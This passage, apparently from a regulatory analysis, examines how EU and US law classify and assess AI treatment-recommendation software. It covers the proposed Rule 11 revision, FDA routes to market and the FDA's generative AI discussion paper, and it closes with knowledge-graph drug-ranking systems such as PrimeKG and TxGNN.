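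COCIR's conclusion follows from a literal reading. Software under the opening clause must be for a disease or condition, and the patient's situation must be critical, serious or non-serious. The exceptions cover all three situations, and the one for non-serious situations has no further condition. The allergy program would therefore stay in class IIa. The maker could not choose a more favourable exception, because the strictest one applies.

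However, this reading leaves some of the proposed words with no effect, which the Commission presumably did not intend. If every output for a critical situation is in class III, no program can be in class IIb for driving clinical management in such a situation, or in class IIa for informing it.

They do have an effect if the text is an incomplete copy of the IMDRF grid. The exceptions mention driving and informing but never "treats or diagnoses", the heaviest level of information. Suppose that a bare reference to a situation means software that treats or diagnoses in that situation. The exceptions then match the coordination group's grid, except that driving and informing in a non-serious situation are missing. Software for those two uses would be in class I by default:

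| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

This reading fits the Commission's stated objective and would put the allergy program in class I, but it relies on words that are not in the text. Another reading also gives every exception some effect, by reserving class III for outputs that carry a "risk of causing" death or irreversible deterioration and leaving the milder exceptions for other software used in critical situations. It stays closer to the wording but still leaves class I empty.

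None of these readings would make class I the norm for treatment software. At most, class I would be open to software that drives or informs decisions about minor conditions. The chemotherapy program would stay in class IIb on the most favourable reading and could move to class III on the strictest. Baker McKenzie's description is therefore closer to the Commission's intention than to the text the Commission wrote.

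COCIR considers the flaw structural and doubts that minor changes to the text would fix it. For class I, though, the legislature might only need to add a few words that limit the class IIa exception for non-serious situations to software that itself treats or diagnoses. To reach a similar result, AESGP would put low-risk software for non-serious situations in class I and base the class on the clinical context, the impact and the time available to intervene before foreseeable harm occurs.

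### Choosing a class by choosing a verb

COCIR also argues that makers could influence their software's class by describing it as "informing" clinical management when other companies would write "driving". The class depends on the intended purpose, which the maker writes, so two similar programs could end up in different classes because of their wording. COCIR objects that the proposal would turn "a soft guidance concept into a hard legal fault line".

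Changing "drive" to "inform" has less effect than COCIR suggests. In a critical situation, it could lower the class from IIb to IIa. In a serious situation, both verbs lead to class IIa, and in a non-serious situation they also lead to the same class, whichever reading is right. COCIR places the problem at the boundary of class I, but the change never moves software into class I. This part of its argument also conflicts with its conclusion that class I is empty.

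If software that drives or informs clinical management in non-serious situations does fall in class I, a maker could lower its software's class by changing how it describes it. For example, it could describe software for back pain as helping a physiotherapist choose exercises when the software actually selects them. That would move the software from class IIa to class I, where no notified body would read the description before the software went on sale.

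COCIR's complaint about the IMDRF definitions is more convincing. Under those definitions, software informs clinical management if it tells a doctor about treatment options, and drives it if it aids treatment. Most treatment recommenders do both. The definition of informing mentions providing options and aggregating information, but it is unclear whether software must do both. If it must, software that gives a single conclusion drives clinical management because it offers no options. Developers in the US have argued with the FDA about much the same point under Criterion 3.

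EU law limits how far a maker can rely on careful wording, because intended purpose also depends on promotional materials and the clinical evaluation. A notified body, which examines software in class IIa and above, can check whether these agree with the stated purpose. Makers already have the same incentive to word the purpose carefully under the current grid, but COCIR considers the ambiguity tolerable there because software described with either verb usually needs a notified body's review.

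### COCIR's alternative based on professional oversight

COCIR would keep the three situations but replace "drive" and "inform" with a different question, whether the maker intends a healthcare professional to oversee the use of the output. Its main proposal gives these classes:

| Patient's situation | Without professional oversight | With professional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIa |
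| Serious | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | I | I |

COCIR argues that authorities can check oversight more easily than a choice of verb. They can ask whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, can reject, override or add to it, and monitors the software's performance over time. They can also ask whether this oversight is clinically meaningful or only a formality.

COCIR draws the idea partly from a 2025 IMDRF document and partly from the human oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act. It points out that Commission staff had suggested aligning Rule 11 with the 2025 document, but the proposed text uses the vocabulary of the 2014 framework. According to COCIR, most legislators outside the EU have avoided or abandoned the 2014 categories.

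Under COCIR's rule, the chemotherapy program would be in class IIa, because an oncologist reviews the ranking. The allergy program would be in class I, even if the maker sold it directly to patients. The rule would give developers a class I that some software could actually qualify for, and it would probably be easier to apply than the Commission's text.

But COCIR's rule also depends on the maker's wording. A company could write "for use under professional oversight" as easily as "informs clinical management", and it would gain more by doing so, because in a critical situation the class would fall from III to IIa. COCIR's questions would help an authority discover that the oversight didn't exist, but perhaps only after the software was in use.

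A more serious objection is that oversight may not reduce risk by that much. A doctor who reviews every recommendation can still approve a bad one, as physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often did when a source seemed to support it. COCIR's draft also doesn't require the software to show the basis for its advice, which the FDA expects under Criterion 4. If an oncologist looked at an unexplained ranking and approved it, that might count as oversight unless an authority insisted on a more meaningful review.

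The draft also omits the risk of a surgical intervention from its class IIb provision for software without oversight, though its class IIa provision for software with oversight includes it. Read literally, the draft could put software whose only serious risk is unnecessary surgery in class I without oversight but in class IIa with it. COCIR surely did not intend this, and a small correction would fix it.

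COCIR also offers a simpler fallback with no class III. Software for critical or serious situations would be in class IIb without oversight and class IIa with it, and everything else would be in class I. This would be easy to apply, but software that recommended treatment to a critically ill patient with no professional involved would be in a lower class than under the current rule. COCIR's members make medical software and have an interest in lower classes.

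### Progress of the reform

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal. National delegations in the Council began examining it article by article on 23 March 2026. By June, according to the Council, they had almost completed a first reading. They welcomed the plans for national authorities to coordinate better on whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to, but several wanted simpler procedures to avoid bottlenecks. Coordination matters for software because it is one of the areas where classifications have diverged most.

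Industry continued to press for changes. In June, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a list of amendments meant to achieve "a more balanced classification of software as a medical device".

The Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December, according to the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The Council adopted its position, known as a general approach, on 8 December (TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*). The TÜV-Verband warned after both votes that fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members include companies that carry out such checks, so they too have a commercial interest in the result.

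The full Parliament plans to vote in early 2027 and must then agree on a single text with the Council. The two can still change Rule 11 until they agree. Developers comparing the drafts should look first at how each treats non-serious situations, because that exception largely determines whether any treatment software can be in class I. The current Rule 11 applies until a new rule takes effect, so a company planning to launch a treatment recommender in the EU should allow time and money for a notified body's assessment.

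## What a developer must do once the software is a device

In the US, the developer's work before sale depends mainly on whether a similar device is already on the market. In the EU, it depends on the class that Rule 11 assigns. Both systems also require the developer to monitor the product after sale. Monitoring matters more for AI software than for most devices because the software changes often.

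### Choosing a US route to market

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. The first dates from 1995, and most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. The FDA has usually placed them in Class II, and most reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

For a 510(k), the developer compares its product with an existing device, the predicate, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance. The technology can differ from the predicate's as long as the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness. The developer therefore starts its search for a predicate with intended use. The maker of the program that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings would search the FDA's public databases for an authorised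 device with that purpose, because a device that reads the same blood test for another purpose would be of little help.

If there is no predicate, US law automatically puts the new device in Class III, even if its risk is low. The developer can file a De Novo request for the FDA to move it to Class I or II. The developer must identify the risks and show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, are enough to manage them. If the FDA agrees, it authorises the product and creates a new type of device, which later developers can use as a predicate. The first company therefore does much to establish what evidence its competitors will need.

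Premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence, is for devices whose risks those controls cannot manage. Software that chose and started treatment for a critically ill patient without a clinician's involvement could plausibly need it.

A developer should settle its regulatory route before its main study, because a 510(k) study may need to compare the device with its predicate, which a De Novo study does not need to do. The developer can discuss both the route and the study design with the FDA through a Q-Submission.

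### A sepsis tool authorised through De Novo

In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests, and sorts hospital patients into four groups by their risk of having or developing sepsis within 24 hours. Software that makes such an urgent prediction does not qualify as Non-Device CDS, even if the maker explains the prediction well.

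The company's validation study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, used data from 2,366 patients to develop the algorithm and from another 698 for external validation. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.81 in the external group, slightly lower than the 0.85 in the development group. A value of 0.81 means that the software would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time.

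The study was observational. It measured how well the score predicted sepsis but did not test whether doctors who saw the score treated patients sooner or saved more lives. A hospital would need other evidence for that, such as a trial or its own before-and-after comparison.

The authorisation created a Class II device type for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. The maker of a competing product with the same intended use can now seek 510(k) clearance, as long as the product meets the special controls for that type. In September 2026 the FDA also issued a Class II rule for software that flags possible heart conditions. A company planning such a product can read the special controls before it designs its study.

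### Authorising later changes in advance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement to that approval. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model several times a year.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review such changes before the developer makes them. The plan describes each change and how the developer will assess it. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress expressly authorised them in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

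Suppose the maker of a sepsis tool wants to retrain it on records from new hospitals. The maker's plan could allow this if the new version reached a stated accuracy on a fixed set of test cases, both overall and in each major group of patients. The company would not release a version that failed. Extending the tool from adults to children would change its intended use, so the company would need a new submission. A hospital should ask the vendor which changes the plan allows and how it will hear about them, because the software may have changed since the hospital last tested it.

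Developers must also report certain adverse events and maintain a quality management system throughout the life of the product. If the software can connect to the internet, they usually need a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

### Patient-facing and generative products

Software that recommends treatment to patients fails Criterion 3, so it must go through one of the same three routes unless its class is exempt from review or another FDA policy covers it. Because no professional reviews the output for the patient, the developer must show that ordinary users can understand it and act on it safely.

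In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI. The designation gives a developer more contact with the agency and priority in review, but it does not permit sale of the product.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised one. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision and received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. The two sources may define "generative device" differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so its clearance is not a precedent for a model that chooses treatments freely.

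### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a request for views on 26 questions. The comment period closed on 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements for future submissions. The FDA leaves open whether it could adopt the ideas under its existing legal powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington.

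The FDA wants a new approach because generative software is hard to test in the usual way. Users can type almost anything, the same question can produce different answers, and the underlying model may change after sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the FDA's paper a comprehensive effort to learn whether existing approaches are sufficient.

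#### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to place each function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving non-directive information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, software that only gives advice can still be high-risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, and so is advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

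The risk also depends on the user, because patients may be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. A long conversation can begin with general information and turn into instructions, so the FDA would assess how whole conversations are likely to develop. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. For tools that tell people when to seek care, the FDA is considering the risks of sending too many people as well as too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that sending too many people to hospital can cause anxiety, waste resources and reduce trust.

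These ideas resemble Criteria 3 and 4, but the paper does not change the FDA's policy on decision support. Covington points out that the grid does not show whether a function is a device in the first place, how its regions correspond to Classes I to III, or what evidence each region would require. For example, a chatbot that ranked chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist might be low on the first axis and high on the second, but its developer could not learn from the grid whether the chatbot needed a clinical trial.

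#### Testing a device's competency

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating these devices before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they test a sample of her knowledge and skills and then observe her in practice. Similarly, a developer would run standard tests on its device and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. This is one possible answer to Weissman and colleagues' question of how to assess software that can discuss any disease.

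The developer would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, data sources and safeguards. A high score for the underlying model would not be enough, since a poor prompt or a faulty search can make a good model give bad answers.

The standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would cover up to ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope, and expressing the right degree of uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including up-to-date knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. Two concern consistency, for example whether the device gives the same advice when a user rephrases a question and whether it performs equally well for different groups of patients. The tenth applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. A device could fail for giving dangerous advice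 or for refusing too many reasonable requests.

A weakness of public tests is that a model may have been trained on the answers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret and carry out part of the assessment. The graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the device's developer and the developer of the model being tested.

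For clinical confirmation, the FDA lists five methods. From least to most demanding, they are:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside real care, with its output hidden from clinicians
- testing it with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output in real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Some devices would not need a prospective study. The choice of comparator could matter as much as the study method. A device might do worse than a panel of specialists but better than the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a long wait or nothing. The FDA also suggests that it may sometimes be right to measure how the clinician and the device perform together. Studies of automation bias support this, since testing the software alone does not measure how often clinicians accept its mistakes.

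Lenz considers the testing methods reasonable but thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device developers already do. She also notes that developers normally set pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write that specification for software whose output varies. Until someone works this out, a developer could choose a pass mark that suits its product.

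#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for stronger monitoring after sale. The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. Developers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Developers could watch for drift, a gradual fall in performance as patients, data or the model change.

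Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, and that early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to developers of such devices, so it has an interest in an easier route to market. Its argument is sound but incomplete, because monitoring finds a dangerous error only after the software has made it with real patients. The exchange is easier to justify for mild conditions and reversible treatments than for chemotherapy.

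Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the ideas for evaluation before sale seem to fit existing processes.

Many developers build on a model that another company controls and can update without asking them. The FDA asks how they should detect such updates and which ones should need its authorisation. Contracts could require notice of changes, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some updates. The agency also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about its training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions without seeing its contents. The FDA acknowledges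 that model developers may have little reason to take part.

### Responses to the discussion paper

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies were among those who sent the more than 500 comments. Provider groups focus on developers' responsibility, and business groups are more concerned about how the agency would use its grid.

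In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence, but opposes using them to decide a device's class or route to market, which existing law already governs. The Chamber also wants the FDA to establish first whether a function is a device, so that the framework does not accidentally cover decision support that falls outside the definition.

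The Chamber asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a device on each axis. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because a small difference in description would lead to a much heavier burden and companies would design around them. These requests conflict, since objective criteria create boundaries, so it is hard to satisfy both. Worked examples would probably help more than definitions, as they do in the FDA's decision support guidance.

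The Chamber objects to any presumption that patient-facing tools carry higher risk. It contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but the FDA's concern also has some support. In the trial that Scimex described, members of the public who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who did not.

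The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies human-like or general ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options and recognising when a case needs urgent attention. Those tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so the disagreement is partly about the name. But if a vendor advertised its product as "FDA-assessed for competency", doctors might think the assessment covered more than the intended use.

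Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a more basic concern among some lawyers, who question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States regulate medical practice, so the more the FDA's assessment resembles a licensing exam, the easier it becomes to argue that the agency has gone beyond regulating products.

### EU assessment and monitoring by class

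In the EU, the developer's first task is to assemble technical documentation that shows how the device meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements. Conformity assessment is the process of checking this. The class determines who does the checking and how often the developer must report on experience after sale:

| Class | Check before sale | Regular report after sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | The developer checks its own compliance | Updated when necessary |
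| IIa | A notified body audits the quality system and samples the technical documentation | At least every two years |
| IIb | The same, with samples from narrower groups of devices | At least every year |
| III | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the documentation for every device | At least every year, with review by the notified body |

Sampling helps companies with many similar products, but a start-up whose only product is a treatment recommender gains nothing from it, because that product will be the sample. The notified body's certificate lasts no more than five years, and the body normally audits the company every year while it is valid. The company must also tell the notified body about significant changes, some of which need approval before release.

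Developers must carry out a clinical evaluation whatever the device's class. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group divides the evaluation of software into three parts. For a program that matches cancer drugs to mutations, the developer would first show that the mutations predict how patients respond to the drugs. Next, it would show that the program reliably produces the right match from the data it receives. Finally, it would show that the results are clinically useful for the intended patients and users.

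Published studies may supply much of the first part, but they cannot show that this particular program works. The amount of evidence should suit the device's purpose and risk. Even for class III, the MDR allows exceptions to the requirement for a clinical investigation. The chemotherapy program, probably in class IIb, might not need a new trial, but its developer would have to convince the notified body that the existing data are enough.

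Once the device is on sale, the developer must collect and analyse experience with it under a written plan, and use the findings to update the clinical evaluation. The developer must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious deterioration in health, and two days if there is a serious public health threat. Incidents involving treatment software are hard to notice. If a patient dies after receiving a poorly chosen drug, the hospital may blame the disease and never contact the developer.

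The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also reduce some of these reporting duties and accept more types of evidence. According to the Council of the European Union, national delegations broadly supported this, but several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

### When a device is also a high-risk AI system

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the great majority of AI medical devices are high-risk. This includes practically all treatment recommenders that use AI, since the current Rule 11 puts them in class IIa or higher.

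The developer of a high-risk system must manage the quality of its training and test data, keep logs, explain the system to users and design it for human oversight. The system must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of this overlaps with the MDR, which already requires risk management and technical documentation, but the rules on data quality and bias are more specific than anything in the MDR.

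A product can fall under the Act without using machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the AI technologies that notified bodies may assess.

#### The 2026 amendment

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Older guides give the earlier date. Another date in the amendment, 2 December 2027, applies to high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, not to software that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

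A device already on the market before August 2028 does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. It is of limited use for AI software, since few companies can leave an AI product unchanged for long. It also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and delay improvements afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so a company that sells to public hospitals should find out whether they count as public authorities.

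The developer's notified body checks the AI Act requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the developer does not need a separate AI certificate. One quality management system can cover both laws. Notified bodies may check these requirements under their existing MDR status if the authorities have confirmed that they have the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A developer choosing a notified body now should ask whether the body intends to apply.

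The Commission must also adopt rules by 2 August 2027 to limit AI Act duties where laws such as the MDR already give equal or better protection. Those rules could remove much of the duplication, but they would arrive only a year before the duties begin, and either the Parliament or the Council could block them.

#### The proposal to take devices out

The medical device industry had asked for a single set of rules under the MDR, and on 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, according to Medical Device Network. Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B. The Council wanted to keep both sets of duties, and its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the final text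 moved only machinery to Section B.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would do the same for medical devices. The MDR would become the main law for AI devices, and the Commission could add AI requirements to it through secondary legislation. By June, several national delegations in the Council supported this, although some wanted to strengthen the Commission's powers to set those requirements.

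The proposal therefore has a reasonable chance of being adopted, but perhaps not by August 2028. Even if the Parliament votes in early 2027 as planned, little more than a year would remain for negotiations with the Council. Separately, if the final text of the proposed Rule 11 allowed some treatment software into class I, that software would no longer need a notified body and would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, even if medical devices stayed where they are on the list.

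## Classifying a platform that ranks treatments from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of things, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and the relationships between them. Several research groups have built software that uses such graphs to rank treatments, and a company could turn that work into a product for hospitals.

The Medical Device Coordination Group counts decision support software as a medical device if it combines "general medical information databases and algorithms with patient-specific data" to recommend treatments for individual patients. A platform that ranks treatments from a knowledge graph closely fits this description. US law has no equally general rule, so two products with the same graph can be classified differently.

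### From many databases to one graph

The platform starts by importing facts that other organisations have collected. PrimeKG, a public graph that several later systems use, is an example. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes combining 20 resources, most of them downloaded in May and June 2021. These included DrugBank for drugs and their interactions, Drug Central for the diseases each drug treats, and SIDER for side effects. From Bgee, a database of where in the body genes are active, the team kept only records that passed a statistical test and a cutoff for high activity.

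The platform then has to recognise when entries in different databases refer to the same thing, which is hardest for diseases. For autism, one medical vocabulary lists 192 subtypes, another lists 37, and a third has six entries. Chandak and colleagues, who built the knowledge graph PrimeKG, chose one disease vocabulary, MONDO, and converted other databases' codes to it. The Mayo Clinic's disease descriptions had no codes, so software proposed matches between the names and the team approved them by hand. They also grouped 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 diseases. Developers who use PrimeKG inherit these decisions. For example, *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, which scored all 7,957 drugs in PrimeKG as possible treatments for Alzheimer's disease, relied on this matching.

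A knowledge graph stores each fact as a link between two items. PrimeKG has 129,375 items and about 4.05 million links of 30 types, including indications (the drug treats the disease) and contraindications (the drug could harm someone who has the disease). Only 9,388 links, or about 0.2%, are indications. More than a third of all links record which genes are active in which parts of the body, and another third record interactions between drugs. Most of the graph is therefore biology from which software might infer a treatment, and very little records treatments that doctors already use. Each PrimeKG link contains only its type and the two items it connects, so a platform that needs a measure of confidence has to add one.

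Later graphs are larger or more detailed. *HypoChainer* (2025) uses a graph derived from RTX-KG2c, which combines 70 public sources and has 6.4 million items and 39.3 million links. *BioMedKG* adds gene and protein sequences and written descriptions to PrimeKG, because PrimeKG contains little detail about its genes and proteins.

### A toy graph

The simplest way to rank drugs from stored links is to follow the paths between each drug and the disease. The graph and numbers in this example are invented. Each link has a confidence between 0 and 1.

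Drug A blocks a protein (0.95), the protein takes part in a process in the body (0.90), and the process contributes to the disease (0.80). The path holds only if all three links do, so the platform multiplies them:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

Drug A also reaches the disease by a second path, which scores 0.50. If the two paths are independent, A's connection to the disease fails only when both paths are wrong. The combined score is therefore:

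1 − (0.316 × 0.50) = 0.842

Drug B has one link to the disease, which comes from a treatment guideline and scores 0.65. The platform ranks A first.

The ranking depends on assumptions that the final scores do not reveal:

| Assumption | Drug A | Drug B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent paths | 0.842 | 0.65 | A |
| Two paths that share their last link | 0.757 | 0.65 | A |
| First path only | 0.684 | 0.65 | A |
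| First path only, with its last link at 0.75 | 0.641 | 0.65 | B |

A's score measures confidence in a chain of biology, while B's measures confidence in a guideline. None of these scores is the probability that a drug will help a patient, and perhaps nobody with the disease has ever taken A. A doctor who saw only 0.842 and 0.65 could not tell that B is the established treatment, so the platform needs to show the path behind each score.

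The patient's details can also change the order. If her medical record lists a condition that contraindicates A, the platform can remove A from the list, which leaves B at the top.

### How TxGNN predicts missing links

Following paths uses only the links already in the graph, but many systems also predict missing links. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) does this to find new uses for existing drugs, which is called drug repurposing. Its network covers 2,620 drugs and 1,669 diseases, and a link means that the drug is indicated for the disease. If two drugs treat many of the same diseases but only one is linked to asthma, the other may be worth testing for asthma.

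Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained a neural network called TxGNN on PrimeKG to make such predictions. TxGNN starts by giving every item in the graph a list of random numbers. In each round of calculation, it adjusts the lists of an item's neighbours for the type of link, averages them and adds the result to the item's own list. After several rounds, the list for a disease reflects the genes, symptoms and drugs around it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors.

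TxGNN scores a drug for a disease using three lists of numbers, one for the disease, one for the drug and one for the relation between them, such as indication. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products into a total, *s*, and converts *s* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

PrimeKG contains no indications for 92% of its diseases. For a disease with little data, TxGNN finds other diseases that share its genes, symptoms, environmental exposures or related diseases. It averages their lists of numbers, giving more weight to the most similar diseases, and blends the result into the disease's own list. It can then rank drugs even for a disease that has no known treatment.

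#### Accuracy

Huang and colleagues compared TxGNN with eight other methods by hiding known treatments and checking whether each method could recover them. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a model that finds every true treatment with no false ones. When they hid drug-disease pairs at random, TxGNN scored 0.913 and the next best method scored 0.873. This is a fairly easy test, because a model can succeed by suggesting drugs similar to the disease's other known treatments.

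In a harder test, the researchers hid all the treatments for a whole group of related diseases, such as cancers or anaemias. TxGNN beat every other method in all nine groups, by 0.5% to 59.3%, with an average gain of 25.7%. The paper's abstract gives a higher gain of 49.2%.

The team also tested TxGNN on ten drug approvals that came after the graph's cutoff date. It generally ranked the new drugs favourably, but placed only two in the top 5% for their disease. The top 5% is about 400 of PrimeKG's drugs, which could help a laboratory decide what to screen but is too many for a doctor's shortlist.

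The team also compared TxGNN's predictions with the records of almost 1.3 million adults at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. Doctors had prescribed TxGNN's top new suggestion for a disease unusually often to patients with that disease, though the association was weaker than for approved drugs. This suggests that many predictions match what doctors already try. It does not show that the drugs worked, and the researchers acknowledge that other differences between patients could have affected the result.

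#### Explanations

A separate part of TxGNN looks for the paths that best explain a prediction. For example, TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs for nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis, a rare disorder of water and salt balance. The path runs from the drug to the gene NPR1, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene AVPR2, and finally to the disease, which is caused by mutations in AVPR2. A doctor could check every link in this path without finding any patient who had taken the drug for the disease.

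The path produces the score in the toy graph, whereas TxGNN computes the score from the lists of numbers and the software finds the path afterwards. Huang and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect how the model produces its scores by keeping only the links that the explanation module considered important, about 15% of the total. TxGNN's accuracy fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the module identifies the links that matter, but 15% of PrimeKG is hundreds of thousands of links, and a user sees only a few of them.

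The team also asked five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists to judge 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, participants' accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide. The study was small, and anyone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time, so it provides little evidence about whether the paths help people reject a bad suggestion, which is the purpose of Criterion 4.

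### Ranking systems since 2025

TxGNN remains a common point of comparison. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) describes it as the state of the art in predicting new uses for drugs and introduces DrugKLM, which combines the structure of a graph with a language model's reasoning about how a drug might work. Users can trace the supporting evidence through drugs, genes and biological pathways.

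*BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system for planning biology experiments, handles known and predicted links separately. One branch retrieves drugs with a recorded link to a protein involved in the disease. The other uses three versions of a neural network to predict new links, and keeps a drug only if at least two suggest it. A language model then assesses the candidates, which rank higher if they are novel as well as plausible. Favoring novelty makes sense in a laboratory, but a doctor would usually prefer the drug with the longest track record.

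These systems start from a disease. A hospital product would also have to account for the patient, which is harder to do and to test. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) presents a system called MM-KG and tests it on 1,244 patients in intensive care. For each patient, the system ranked five drugs that the patient had received, only one of which counted as correct, based on a path in PrimeKG. MM-KG ranked that drug first 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and about 30% or less in the three comparison conditions.

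This is a clear improvement, but "correct" here means that the graph supports the drug, not that the drug helped the patient. Doctors had also given the patient the other four.

The same paper reports a more worrying result for a rival model, an adapted version of GraphCare-BAT. It performed about as well as MM-KG on the full test, but its score rose from 60.9% to 64.5% when the researchers removed all information about the patient. The model was ranking drugs by their general properties rather than their relation to the patient. Before buying a platform, a hospital could run a similar check by entering records for very different patients with the same diagnosis and seeing whether the ranking changes. A platform that fails this check is still a device in the EU if its maker sells it for choosing an individual patient's treatment.

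### Language models that answer from medical graphs

Other systems retrieve the relevant part of the graph, and a language model writes an answer from it. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) builds its graph from clinical guidelines instead of molecular databases. It divides each guideline into units that contain a single recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario, then extracts links such as indication, contraindication and monitoring. It also retrieves the cases of similar patients.

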